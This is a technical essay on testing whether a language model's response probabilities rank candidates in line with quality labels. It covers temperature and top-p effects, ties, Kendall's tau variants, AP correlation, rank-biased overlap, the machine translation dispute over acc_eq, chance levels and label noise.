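Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for the same three settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). An ignored setting can mislead a tester more easily than an error would. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out in a blog post about the change that a request can remain valid but lose the control an application expected. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 might report the results as greedy decoding when the model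 was sampling normally.

Moonshot AI does not let developers change the temperature of its model Kimi K2.6, fixes top-p at 0.95, and returns one response per request. Developers can still use best-of-n by sending the same request several times and scoring the responses themselves, as they can with the other providers' models. For a user who sends one request, the provider's default sampling matters, so a measure that describes only greedy decoding would be a poor guide.

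The loss of log-probabilities is a bigger obstacle to testing rank agreement. Without them, a tester has to estimate a response's probability from how often the model writes it. This is feasible for one-word answers. In 200 requests, an answer with a 7% probability would appear about 14 times and one with a 3% probability about six times, which is usually enough to order them. A long response may never occur twice, so a full test on long responses generally requires a model whose weights researchers can run themselves, which also lets them choose any sampling method.

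Reasoning makes the probability of a reply harder to calculate even with full access. The model first writes some reasoning z and then a reply y, so the probability of the reply is an average over everything the model might have written first:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z), summing over all possible reasoning z

Suppose the model is equally likely to write two pieces of reasoning, and the reply has a probability of 0.60 after one and 0.02 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.31, but a tester who tried only one piece of reasoning would estimate it as 0.60 or 0.02. Averaging over many samples of reasoning gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

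### Temperature and top-p act on tokens

The calculations for whole responses also simplify how temperature works. In the earlier greedy decoding example, the policy starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, but the best "No" response is twice as probable as the best "Yes" response (0.36 against 0.18). Suppose each continuation is a single token, and that besides the most likely continuation there are seven others after "Yes" and one other after "No", each with a probability of 0.1 given the first token.

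Squaring the probabilities of whole responses would make the best "No" response four times as probable as the best "Yes" response. But a real system with T = 0.5 applies the temperature at each step, so the probability of starting with "Yes" rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. The main continuation after "Yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.09/(0.09 + 7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.56, while the one after "No" rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. The best "Yes" response then has a probability of about 0.39, and the best "No" response about 0.30.

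Lowering the temperature has reversed the policy ranking. A researcher who calculates log-probabilities at temperature 1 to judge a system that runs at 0.5 may therefore be testing the wrong ranking. Applying the system's settings at every step, before multiplying the token probabilities, fixes this.

Top-p can have a more drastic effect. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the model can choose A or B but not C. Suppose the most likely response starting with C has a probability of 0.9 after its first token, and the most likely one starting with A has a probability of 0.2 after its first token. The full response starting with C then has a probability of 0.09 and the one starting with A has 0.06, but the system can generate only the one starting with A.

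A response that contains even one excluded token cannot be sampled. If the allowed set held exactly 95% of the probability at every step, only about one in 28,000 responses of 200 tokens drawn at temperature 1 would contain no excluded token. The true share is higher, because a single token can have nearly all the probability, so the allowed set often holds more than 95%. But many responses in a fixed candidate set, especially those from other models, could have zero probability under the system's actual settings, and the policy ranking would still order them.

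Even greedy decoding isn't perfectly predictable in deployed systems. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that responses can still vary slightly at a temperature of 0.

### Fixed candidates and repeated meanings

A policy will rarely write a given candidate again, whatever its rank. If the tokens of a 200-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Dividing the five candidates' probabilities by their total gives the probability of each one if the policy writes one of the five. If the five make up only a tiny share of what the policy writes, the average quality of its responses depends almost entirely on the others.

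Results on fixed candidates can still be informative if the candidates represent kinds of responses that the policy writes. A policy that strongly prefers polite, accurate candidates may also tend to write polite, accurate text. The formula cannot establish this generalisation, which needs experiments that compare rank agreement with the quality of generated text.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by drawing the candidates from the policy itself. The plain average of the candidates' quality then estimates the policy's average quality, because more probable responses already appear more often in the sample. Also weighting the candidates by probability would count probability twice, which in a large sample gives the expected quality at a response-level temperature of 0.5.

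We can also use agreement within such a sample to tell whether the policy would improve if it concentrated on its most probable responses. The derivative of expected quality with respect to 1/T is the covariance between log-probability and quality. A slightly lower response-level temperature therefore raises average quality if more probable responses tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. Both U and V improve with more draws and a good scorer, but at a temperature of 0.5, V improves while U falls from 4.11 to 2.44.

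Many responses can also share a meaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, a language model often concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which can take many forms, such as paraphrases or reordered explanations. Suppose a policy can give a correct answer in 45 wordings, each with a probability of 2%, and a wrong answer in only one wording, with a probability of 10%. The policy answers correctly 90% of the time, but in a candidate set with one wording of each answer, the wrong answer would rank first, with five times the probability of the correct one.

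Sampling at a response-level temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability from 10% to 36%, because squaring the response probabilities favours the answer with all its probability in one wording. Summing the probabilities of each answer's wordings before ranking gives the right order at temperature 1, but someone has to find the wordings and decide which ones mean the same thing.

Near-duplicates can also distort the quality ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe how a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often raters prefer a response to a randomly drawn candidate. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, so X ranks first. If we add a near-copy of Y that everyone considers slightly worse than Y, X still wins 60% of comparisons against the other two candidates, but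 Y wins 40% against X and 100% against its copy, for an average of 70%. Y now ranks above X, although 60% of raters still prefer X to Y.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a remedy that weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Candidates in a crowded area then count less in training. A similar weight could stop a rank measure from counting ten paraphrases of one answer as ten separate answers. However, the result depends on how a researcher measures distance between responses. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" are almost identical as strings, but merging them would hide the difference that matters to a patient.

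## How ties change the score

Every example so far has had a strict quality order, but real quality labels often rate several responses equally. A policy almost never gives two different texts exactly the same probability, because each log-probability is a sum of many decimal numbers. A rank agreement test therefore usually compares a policy ranking without ties to a quality ranking with many.

The number of ties depends on the scale. Pass or fail labels on five responses always tie at least four of the ten pairs. If a judge model used each score from 1 to 10 equally often, at least two of five responses would tie about 70% of the time. If it gave only 7s, 8s and 9s, at least two would always tie.

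Rubrics that add up points also produce ties. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe a translation rubric that generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. All flawless translations tie at zero, and a translation with five minor errors ties with one that has a single major error. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) report that 15% to 53% of human-scored pairs tie in the translation test sets they examined.

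A policy's ranking can also have ties, though for other reasons. When a tester estimates probabilities from how often each response appears, all responses that never appear tie at zero. So do the responses that a top-p setting excludes.

### Equal quality or unknown order

A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is better and the label doesn't show which. For example, two programs that pass the same tests are equally good if the user only needs working code. If the user also has to maintain the code, one may be much better, but the tests don't measure how easy it is to maintain.

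If two tied responses are equally good, their order in the policy's ranking shouldn't affect the score. If one is better but we don't know which, the policy is either right or wrong about the pair, and a neutral estimate gives it half credit.

Urbano and Marrero mention a stricter approach, which they leave to future work, where an observer who ranks one of two truly equal items above the other has made a mistake. This is reasonable for a reward model, which should give equal scores to equally good responses. It is too strict for a policy, which can write "heart attack" more often than "myocardial infarction" without being wrong, even if both are perfect answers.

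They also consider treating two responses as tied when their scores are within some threshold of each other, but such ties can be inconsistent. With scores of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third don't tie.

### Tau-a, tau-b and gamma

Suppose a policy ranks five responses and an automatic checker labels them pass, fail, pass, fail, fail, from highest ranked to lowest. Six of the ten pairs compare a pass with a fail, and the other four are ties. The policy orders five of the six correctly and gets one wrong by ranking the first fail above the second pass.

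Let C be the number of concordant pairs, D the number of discordant pairs and N the number of all pairs. Let U₁ and U₂ be the numbers of pairs that each ranking leaves untied. Three common versions of Kendall's tau have the same numerator but different denominators:

- tau-a = (C − D)/N = 4/10 = 0.40
- tau-b = (C − D)/√(U₁ × U₂) = 4/√(10 × 6) ≈ 0.52
- gamma = (C − D)/(C + D) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops every tied pair, so a policy that ranks both passing responses first scores 1. The same policy scores 0.60 on tau-a and 0.77 on tau-b.

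Tau-a is the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties. Here the passes can be ordered in two ways and the fails in six, which gives 12 possible quality rankings. Tau ranges from 0 to 0.8 across them and averages 0.40. According to Urbano and Marrero, Kendall meant tau-a for measuring an observer's accuracy against a true order without ties. An observer who ties two items gets no credit for that pair because they failed to distinguish them. In a policy test, the ties are usually in the labels, so tau-a lowers the policy's score because the checker is coarse.

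Tau-b measures agreement between two rankings when neither is treated as the truth. Its denominator is the geometric mean of the number of untied pairs in each ranking. Tau-b can reach 1 only if both rankings tie the same pairs, so a policy that never ties responses can't score 1 when the labels contain ties.

For a single prompt, if the policies have no ties, all three denominators depend only on the labels, so the measures put any set of policies in the same order. The choice of measure can change that order when a researcher averages over prompts.

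| Passes among five responses | Untied pairs | Highest tau-a | Highest tau-b | Highest gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0 or 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Suppose the candidates are the policy's own samples, and training raises the number that pass from three of five to four. The highest possible tau-a falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If all five pass, tau-a is 0, so a policy that always succeeds gets the same score as one that orders its responses at random.

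Gamma avoids this ceiling but weights pairs unequally across prompts. Getting one more pair wrong lowers gamma by 0.50 on a prompt with one pass and by 0.33 on a prompt with two. Tau-a falls by 0.20 in both cases. Researchers also have to drop prompts where gamma is undefined, and should report how many they dropped.

### The area under the ROC curve

With pass or fail labels, gamma is closely related to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. The curve plots the share of all passes found against the share of all fails found at each point down the policy's ranking.

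In the example, the curve rises to 1/2 at the first pass, moves right by 1/3 at the first fail, and rises to 1 at the second pass. It then moves right to the edge over the last two fails. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

The area is also the probability that the policy ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen fail. Here it is 5/6, because five of the six pass-fail pairs are concordant. If the policy has no ties, gamma is twice the area minus 1, or 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67. The area for a pass or fail test is therefore a measure of rank agreement that gives each untied pair equal weight.

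### Ties in AP correlation

Top-weighted measures have the same problem with an extra complication, because tied items have no definite rank from which to take a weight.

Urbano and Marrero extend AP correlation in two ways. Their accuracy version, like tau-a, averages over the possible orders of the tied items. In their example, the true order is A B C D E F, and an observer ranks C first and A second, ties B, D and F, and puts E last. The six ways to break the tie give AP correlations between 0.09 and 0.32, with an average of 0.21. They derive a formula that gives this average directly, which is useful because ten tied items have over 3.6 million possible orders.

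The same averaging works when the ties are in the quality ranking. At each rank of the policy ranking, each response above counts as 1 if it is better than the response at that rank, 0 if it is worse and 1/2 if it is tied. If the policy's order is pass, fail, pass, fail, fail, the shares at ranks 2 to 5 are 1/1, 0.5/2, 2.5/3 and 3/4. They average 0.708, so AP correlation is 0.42. Putting both passes first would give 0.54, which is again the highest score possible with these ties.

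The agreement version follows tau-b. It compares each item only with those above its tied group, does this once in each ranking's order, and averages the two results. This has a drawback for a policy test. When the calculation follows the policy's order, a pair of passes adds nothing to the concordant count but still counts towards the total, so it lowers the score as much as a discordant pair. For a policy that puts both passes first, the result in the policy's order is only 0.08, although the other result is 1.

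The other half, which follows the order of the quality ranking, is a sensible measure by itself. It compares each response only with responses that have a strictly better label. With pass or fail labels, it takes the share of passes that the policy ranks above each fail and averages those shares over the fails, which again gives the area under the ROC curve. The result is gamma, with no top weighting.

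### Ties as an inner product

Vigna handles ties with a geometric definition that represents each ranking as a list of numbers, one for each pair of items. The number is 1 if the first item is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two tie. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives their inner product. This equals C − D, because a tie in either ranking contributes zero.

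The geometric length of each list, which Vigna calls its "untieness", is the square root of its number of untied pairs. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives tau-b, the same way you would calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

The weighted coefficient multiplies each pair's product by its weight before adding, and uses the same weights to compute the lengths. It lies between −1 and 1, and a ranking compared with itself scores 1 even if it has ties, unless all its items are tied.

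Vigna still needs a rank for each tied item, so he breaks the ties in each ranking by the order in the other, then averages over the two sets of ranks. For hyperbolic weighted tau, this gives the largest weight among tied passes to the one the policy prefers.

The table applies these measures to two passes (P) and three fails (F). AP correlation takes its weights from the policy ranking and gives half credit for ties.

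| Policy order | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma | AP correlation | Hyperbolic weighted tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P P F F F | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| P F P F F | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| P F F P F | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| F P P F F | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The last two policies each have two discordant pairs, and all three unweighted measures score them equally. But under greedy decoding, the first would write a correct response and the second a wrong one. Both top-weighted measures reflect this difference because they use the policy's ranks. Top weighting can therefore still be useful with pass or fail labels, but the weights have to come from the policy's ranking because the labels can't provide them.

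### Three versions of rank-biased overlap

Corsi and Urbano describe three versions of RBO for different kinds of tie. They differ in how they calculate the agreement at each depth.

The w-variant, from Webber and colleagues' original work, treats tied items as truly equal. All items in a tied group take the group's top rank, as when two athletes share second place. A list can then have more than d items at depth d, so the agreement at that depth is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in the two lists down to that depth.

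The a-variant treats the order of tied responses as unknown and averages over all the ways to break the ties. If two responses tie for first place, each has a 50% chance of being ranked first, so each counts as half an item at depth 1. The b-variant has the same numerator, but its denominator is smaller when there are ties, as in tau-b. This makes a ranking with ties agree perfectly with itself.

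Suppose two responses pass and the policy ranks one of them first. No policy could do better at depth 1, yet the agreement is 0.67 under the w-variant, 0.50 under the a-variant and 0.71 under the b-variant. Reporting the highest score the labels allow alongside the actual score therefore helps when testing policies.

Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items are truly equal and the other two when their order is unknown. To see how much this matters, they examined search systems from the TREC Web tracks of 2009 to 2014. On average, 77% of runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries) contained ties, and 26% of documents were tied, in groups of 12.5 documents.

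They then compared 9,256 pairs of rankings with ties, using each variant and ordinary RBO with the ties broken. The average difference was at most about 0.02, but about 4% of comparisons differed by more than 0.1 and another 8% by between 0.01 and 0.1. In the most extreme cases, the score moved by 1, the full range of the scale. These cases mostly involved rankings with nearly everything tied or with ties near the top.

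In artificial rankings with 54% of items tied on average, the score changed by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons. Candidate sets with pass or fail labels have a similar or higher share of ties, so they may be closer to the artificial rankings than to the TREC data. But candidate sets are much shorter, and both rankings of a set contain the same items.

### Breaking ties by an identifier

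A common shortcut is to sort tied items by an arbitrary identifier, such as a document number, as the standard TREC evaluation program does. Corsi and Urbano found that this inflates RBO, because items that tie in both rankings end up in the same order in both. If two judge models each give all five responses an 8, neither ranks any response above another, but sorting by identifier produces two identical rankings and a tau of 1.

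In most policy tests only the quality ranking has ties, so an identifier unrelated to the policy's probabilities adds noise without favouring either direction. An identifier related to those probabilities can bias the score. This happens if a program saves the responses in order of the policy's probability and then sorts them by label. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, so every tied pair agrees with the policy. In the example of pass, fail, pass, fail, fail, tau rises from an average of 0.40 to 0.80. Saving the responses in the opposite order would give a tau of 0.

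Grouping stored responses by the model that wrote them can cause a milder version of this problem if the policy also tends to give more probability to the stronger models' text. Random tie-breaking avoids the bias but gives a different result on each run. It is better to compute the average over all possible tie-breaks directly, as tau-a and the a-variant of RBO do.

### The dispute in machine translation

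Machine translation researchers have argued about ties for years because they have to evaluate automatic metrics that score translations. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which several systems translate the same texts, people score the translations, and the organisers check how well each metric's scores match the human scores. A metric's task is more like a reward model's than a policy's.

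*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) pointed out that existing versions of tau give a metric no credit for correctly scoring two translations as equal, although up to 53% of pairs in the paper's data were tied. Some versions can also be gamed. With gamma, for example, a metric can avoid a penalty on a pair by giving both translations the same score. If our policy had tied its second and third responses, gamma would have risen from 0.67 to 1.

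Tau-b is undefined for a sentence if a metric gives all of its translations the same score. If a researcher leaves such sentences out of the average, the metric is not penalized for failing to distinguish between translations that are hard to rank.

Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simple accuracy instead, acc_eq. It is the share of all pairs on which the metric agrees with people, whether they prefer one translation or consider the two equal:

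acc_eq = (C + pairs tied in both rankings)/N

This would put metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, since they almost never produce exact ties. The researchers therefore added *tie calibration*, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. For each metric, they choose the ε that gives the highest acc_eq on the test set.

Suppose a policy gives our five responses length-normalised log-likelihoods of −1.00, −1.10, −1.15, −2.00 and −2.10. With ε = 0, it gets the five concordant pairs right, so acc_eq is 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the first three responses tie, as do the last two. One concordant pair is now wrongly tied, but the two passes and one pair of fails are now correctly tied, so acc_eq rises to 0.6.

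Perrella and colleagues object that tie calibration favours metrics with continuous scores, because a small change in ε can adjust their number of ties to match the human data. Metrics that give only whole-number scores can't be adjusted this finely. To test the objection, the researchers added random noise to the scores of two such metrics, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. It contains no information about quality, so it should not improve a metric's result in a fair evaluation.

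But when few human scores were tied, the noisy versions did significantly better than the originals. In a simulated Chinese–English test set without any human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM ranked second and the original ranked second to last. Choosing ε on separate data didn't solve the problem, because the ranking of metrics then depended on whether that data and the test set had similar shares of ties.

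One of the inventors of acc_eq has since criticised it on other grounds. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) object that it ignores how much two translations differ, so many tiny differences can outweigh a few serious ones. Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, pools the score differences between translations of the same text over all texts, then calculates the Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. A tie is a difference of zero, so it needs no special rule.

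They tested both measures by treating two further rounds of human scoring as if they were metrics. Human scorers should rank highest, and on English–German data from 2023 they ranked first and second under the new measure but fifth and eighth under acc_eq. On 2024 data, a deliberately handicapped metric, given the translation but not the original text, ranked 16th out of 26 under the new measure and sixth under acc_eq.

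The measure's weakness is that one extreme score can change the result considerably. This would be a serious problem with raw log-probabilities, where a single long response can be 100 units away from the rest. With probabilities instead, the measure's numerator uses the same products of probability gaps and quality gaps that determine a policy's expected quality.

Despite these objections, acc_eq with tie calibration was still the official measure for individual texts at WMT in 2025. The results surprised the organisers. Lavie and colleagues report that three simple baselines that compare a translation with a human reference took the top places, ahead of trained metrics that had done well in recent years. A bias towards continuous scores can't fully explain this, because many trained metrics produce continuous scores too.

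For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would collect human scores from 0 to 100 and rank entries by their correlation with those scores, but its task description left the details of the measure for later. A finer scale reduces exact ties, although annotators may still favour round numbers. WMT (2026) also added a pass or fail task in which systems must identify error-free translations. This task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals tau-b when both rankings have only two levels.

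Practice differs elsewhere too. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken language translation, uses tau-b for individual segments.

acc_eq also has a disadvantage for policies because it penalizes them when equally good responses don't have nearly equal probabilities. That makes sense for a metric or a reward model, whose scores are supposed to represent quality. But a policy can serve its users well while strongly preferring one of several correct answers, so gamma or the area under the ROC curve suits it better when tied responses are truly equal.

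### When the best responses tie

Ties near the top affect top-weighted measures most. Urbano and Marrero illustrate this with a pair of rankings that have a tau of 0.891 and an AP correlation of 0.883 without ties. Ties at the bottom lower these to 0.874 and 0.873. Ties at the top lower tau only slightly more, to 0.866, but they lower AP correlation to 0.788.

Ties also tend to accumulate at the top as models improve. Perrella and colleagues attribute part of the rise in tied translation scores to better systems, since every perfect translation gets the same maximum score. Top ties will also accumulate in any candidate set where most responses get full marks.

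Suppose five of ten responses tie for best and the other five tie for worst. No order among the best five is more correct than another, but hyperbolic weights give the response at rank 1 five times the weight of the one at rank 5. Breaking the tie arbitrarily therefore makes one good response count far more than an equally good one. Averaging the weights within each group is fairer. Each of the best five then gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 ≈ 0.46, and each of the others gets about 0.13.

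Every pair of a good and a bad response now has the same weight, about 0.59. If the measure also drops the tied pairs, it is identical to gamma. Sharing the weights therefore removes any top weighting based on quality ranks, as it should, because all good responses have the same label.

If the measure keeps tied pairs in its denominator, top weighting makes the problem worse. The pairs among the five best responses, which are tied, make up 22% of all pairs and so carry 22% of the weight under tau. They carry 35% under hyperbolic weighted tau and 44% under AP correlation. A researcher who chose one of these top-weighted measures to learn how well the policy orders its best responses would put the most weight on pairs that the labels don't order. Asking raters to compare the five best responses directly would supply the missing preferences with only ten more comparisons per prompt.

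## Chance levels, variance and noisy labels

Even if the labels order every pair, a score such as 0.1 means little unless we know what a random ranking would score on average and how much that score would vary by luck. This average is the measure's *chance level*.

Kendall's tau has a chance level of zero, because reversing any ranking of the candidates reverses the sign of its score. AP correlation also averages zero, because each response in a random ranking is, on average, in the right order with half of those above it, so every rank contributes 1/2. Any weighted tau whose weights come from only one ranking averages zero as well, since shuffling the other ranking leaves the weights unchanged and makes each pair concordant half the time. Hyperbolic weighted tau is the average of two such scores, so its chance level is also zero. *Extending rank correlation coefficients to relevance profiles*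 (Vezzuto, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, also gives zero for all three measures.

### Weights that mix both rankings

Some coefficients give each item a single weight that depends on its rank in both lists. In *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, Lombardo examines a version of tau that adds each item's weights from the two lists, then weights each pair of items by the product of their totals. This version's chance level is below zero.

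If the policy ranks X first and the raters rank Y first, each response has a large weight from one of the lists, and multiplying the weights makes their pair especially heavy. But this pair is always discordant, since the policy puts X above Y and the raters put Y above X. Two random rankings usually have different first choices, so the heaviest pair tends to lower the score. Adding the weights throughout avoids the problem, because the result is then the average of the two single-ranking scores.

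With 1/r weights, the chance level of the multiplied version is −0.07 for lists of five and −0.11 for lists of ten. With 1/r² weights, the levels are −0.25 and −0.37, respectively. A policy that scores 0 on such a coefficient has therefore done better than chance, by a larger margin on longer lists.

Lombardo shows how large the effect can be with a list of 1,382 films, ordered by average user rating. A random ranking scored 1.8% on ordinary tau, but −27.5% with 1/r weights and −52.6% with 1/(r + 1)² weights. Someone who saw only the last figure would conclude that the ranking was badly wrong, when it was unrelated to the ratings.

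The proposed correction rescales the scores so that random rankings average zero, while −1 and 1 stay fixed. A straight line can't do this, so the correction uses two quadratic curves that meet smoothly at the old chance level. Their shape depends on the mean and variance of the random scores and on how much of the variance lies below the mean. Lombardo calculates these values exactly from all possible orders for up to ten items, and estimates them from random samples for longer lists. After correction, the random film ranking scored 0.1% with the first set of weights and 1.5% with the second.

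A further test moves the last film to first place and shifts all the others down by one:

| Coefficient | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Weighted tau, 1/r | 75.5% | 76.2% |
| Weighted tau, 1/(r + 1)² | 26.6% | 77.2% |

(The film positions that Lombardo lists fit the opposite change, with the best film moved to last place. The scores are the same either way, because these coefficients treat the two rankings alike.)

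Here the correction removes nearly all of the difference between the two weightings, but they still aren't interchangeable. For another ranking, based on simplified ratings from a later period, the corrected scores were 38.6% and 70.2%. The correction adjusts for the chance level but doesn't determine how much weight the top ranks should get.

The correction also can't change which of two rankings of the same list scores higher, because it always maps a higher score to a higher score. Averages over many prompts can still change order, because the curves stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

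AP correlation needs no correction, but it would barely drop in the same test. If the worst film is first and the others are in the correct order, every lower rank has exactly one wrong film above it, so the score is 1 − 2H/(n − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). For 1,382 films that is 0.989, compared with 0.87 for hyperbolic weighted tau. With five responses, AP correlation gave a score of −0.04 for the same kind of mistake, so its sensitivity to one terrible first choice depends heavily on list length.

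### Measures of overlap

Overlap measures have much higher chance levels. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines *average overlap* as the unweighted average of the agreement at each depth, whereas RBO gives less weight to greater depths.

If a policy ranks n responses at random, each of its top d responses has a d/n chance of being among the d best. The expected agreement at depth d is therefore d/n, and averaging over all depths gives (n + 1)/(2n). That is 0.6 for five responses and 0.55 for ten. Even a completely reversed list of five scores 0.42, because the two lists must share more items as the depth approaches five.

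For RBO, the chance level on a full list is (1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p)), if we count agreement beyond the last response as complete. With five responses, it is 0.39 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.9, so an RBO of 0.85 at p = 0.9 is barely better than random.

NDCG has the same problem. With our usual qualities of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0, a random order scores 0.80 on average, because even a bad order gets most of the maximum score. Ma and colleagues reported 0.92 for their reward models, which is hard to interpret without the corresponding score for a random order. For recommender systems, Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) have worked out the expected value and variance of a score based on average precision when the recommendations are random.

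A simple chance correction for a measure with a maximum of 1 is to subtract the chance level and divide by 1 minus the chance level. With a chance level of 0.6, the order B A C D E's average overlap of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Unlike Lombardo's correction, this doesn't preserve the bottom of the scale, but overlap measures have no natural minimum of −1 to preserve.

### How much chance scores vary

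One might expect top-weighted measures to be noisier than tau, because they rely on fewer pairs. For AP correlation that is mostly untrue.

Let C(i) again be the number of responses that the policy correctly places above the one at rank i. In a random ranking, the response at rank i is equally likely to be the best of the first i, the worst, or anything in between. C(i) is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to i − 1, so its variance is (i² − 1)/12. The C values at different ranks are independent, because where a response fits among the earlier ones does not depend on how those are ordered.

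Both measures are built from these independent numbers. The concordant pairs in tau are the sum of all the C(i), and tau is 4 ΣC(i)/(n(n − 1)) − 1. Adding the variances gives n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72 for the sum, so

variance of tau = 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

AP correlation instead averages C(i)/(i − 1) over n − 1 ranks. Dividing by i − 1 changes each variance to (i + 1)/(12(i − 1)), which is (1 + 2/(i − 1))/12. Doubling the average multiplies the variance by four, so

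variance of AP correlation = (n − 1 + 2H)/(3(n − 1)²)

with H as before.

The table also gives the variance of hyperbolic weighted tau with weights from one ranking, which is the sum of the variances and covariances of all the weighted pairs.

| Responses | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | Hyperbolic weighted tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
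| 50 | 0.0095 | 0.0080 | 0.0317 |

AP correlation is almost exactly as variable as tau for five responses and slightly less variable for eight or more. It averages its terms with equal weight, which is close to the most precise weighting possible because their variances are fairly similar. Tau gives the lower ranks far more weight than the higher ones, which wastes some information.

So top weighting doesn't necessarily reduce precision, but hyperbolic weights do. With 50 responses, they give a score with over three times the variance of tau, because the first response has 22% of the total weight. The score of a random ordering therefore depends heavily on whether its first choice happens to be good, and the other 49 responses can't average out that chance variation. The usual version averages the scores from both sets of weights, which can't raise this variance and may lower it.

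These formulas describe a policy whose ordering is unrelated to response quality. They are suitable for checking whether a policy beats chance, but less suitable for comparing two policies that both beat chance, because those policies' errors won't be distributed like random ones.

### Significance tests

Standard software has no built-in significance test for the weighted measures. SciPy computes weighted tau but gives no p-value, because the distribution of the score for random rankings is unknown, even with the default hyperbolic weights. Yilmaz and colleagues noted that Kendall's tau has a known distribution, which allows hypothesis tests, and left the distribution of AP correlation to future work.

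A *permutation test* doesn't need a formula. The tester shuffles the policy's scores among the candidates, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real ranking. Five responses have only 120 orders, so a computer can check them all.

A single ranking of five responses is weak evidence, so most of the evidence has to come from using many prompts. Of the 120 possible orders, one has a tau of 1 and four have a tau of 0.8, so a random ranking scores 0.8 or more 4.2% of the time. It scores 0.6 or more 12% of the time. Over 500 prompts with five responses each, the average tau of a random policy has a standard deviation of √(0.167/500) ≈ 0.018, so an average above about 0.04 is very unlikely to be luck. To test an average, the tester shuffles the responses within each prompt and recalculates the average across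 prompts.

According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), a permutation test is exact when the null hypothesis is that two variables are independent, but not necessarily when it is only that their correlation is zero. Suppose a policy's probable responses are all mediocre, while its improbable ones are either excellent or terrible. Probability and quality could then be related but have zero correlation, and an ordinary permutation test could reject the hypothesis of zero correlation too often or too rarely. Dividing the correlation by an estimate of its standard error fixes this in large samples, and the test remains exact if the variables are independent.

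Beating chance is also a low bar for a language model, since a shared bias towards length can be enough. Comparing the model with a simple rule, such as ranking the same responses by length, is a more demanding test.

### Where the labels are least reliable

Raters make mistakes and disagree, most of all when two responses are close in quality, so the quality ranking we have so far taken as correct may contain errors. If the best responses are also the closest to each other in quality, a top-weighted measure gives the most weight to the least reliable labels.

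Whether they are the closest depends on the data. The disagreement in Vigna's Wikipedia rankings was mostly at the bottom, but in the TREC 8 evaluation the closest systems were in the middle. Kutlu and colleagues grouped its 129 systems so that no two in a group differed significantly. Five groups covered the systems ranked 8th to 94th, while the other 42 needed ten.

Labels are noisiest where scores bunch together. Wikipedia has a few very important articles and millions of minor ones, so its scores bunch at the bottom. When a strong model writes the candidates, most of them may be good, so their scores are more likely to bunch at the top. None of this evidence is about language model responses, so a researcher should have several people label the same top pairs and measure their agreement on those pairs separately.

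We can calculate how much the noise affects rank correlation. *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results and the True System Performance* (Urbano and Marrero, 2016) estimates how closely a measured ranking of search systems matches the true one. The expected tau between the two rankings is 1 minus twice the average probability that a pair is in the wrong order. The expected AP correlation uses a weighted average instead.

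Suppose that raters judge each pair of our five responses separately. They get the two best in the right order 60% of the time and every other pair 95% of the time. A policy that ranks all five perfectly would then have these expected scores:

| Measure | Weight of the two best | Expected score of a perfect policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 10% | 0.83 |
| Hyperbolic weighted tau | 16% | 0.79 |
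| AP correlation | 25% | 0.73 |

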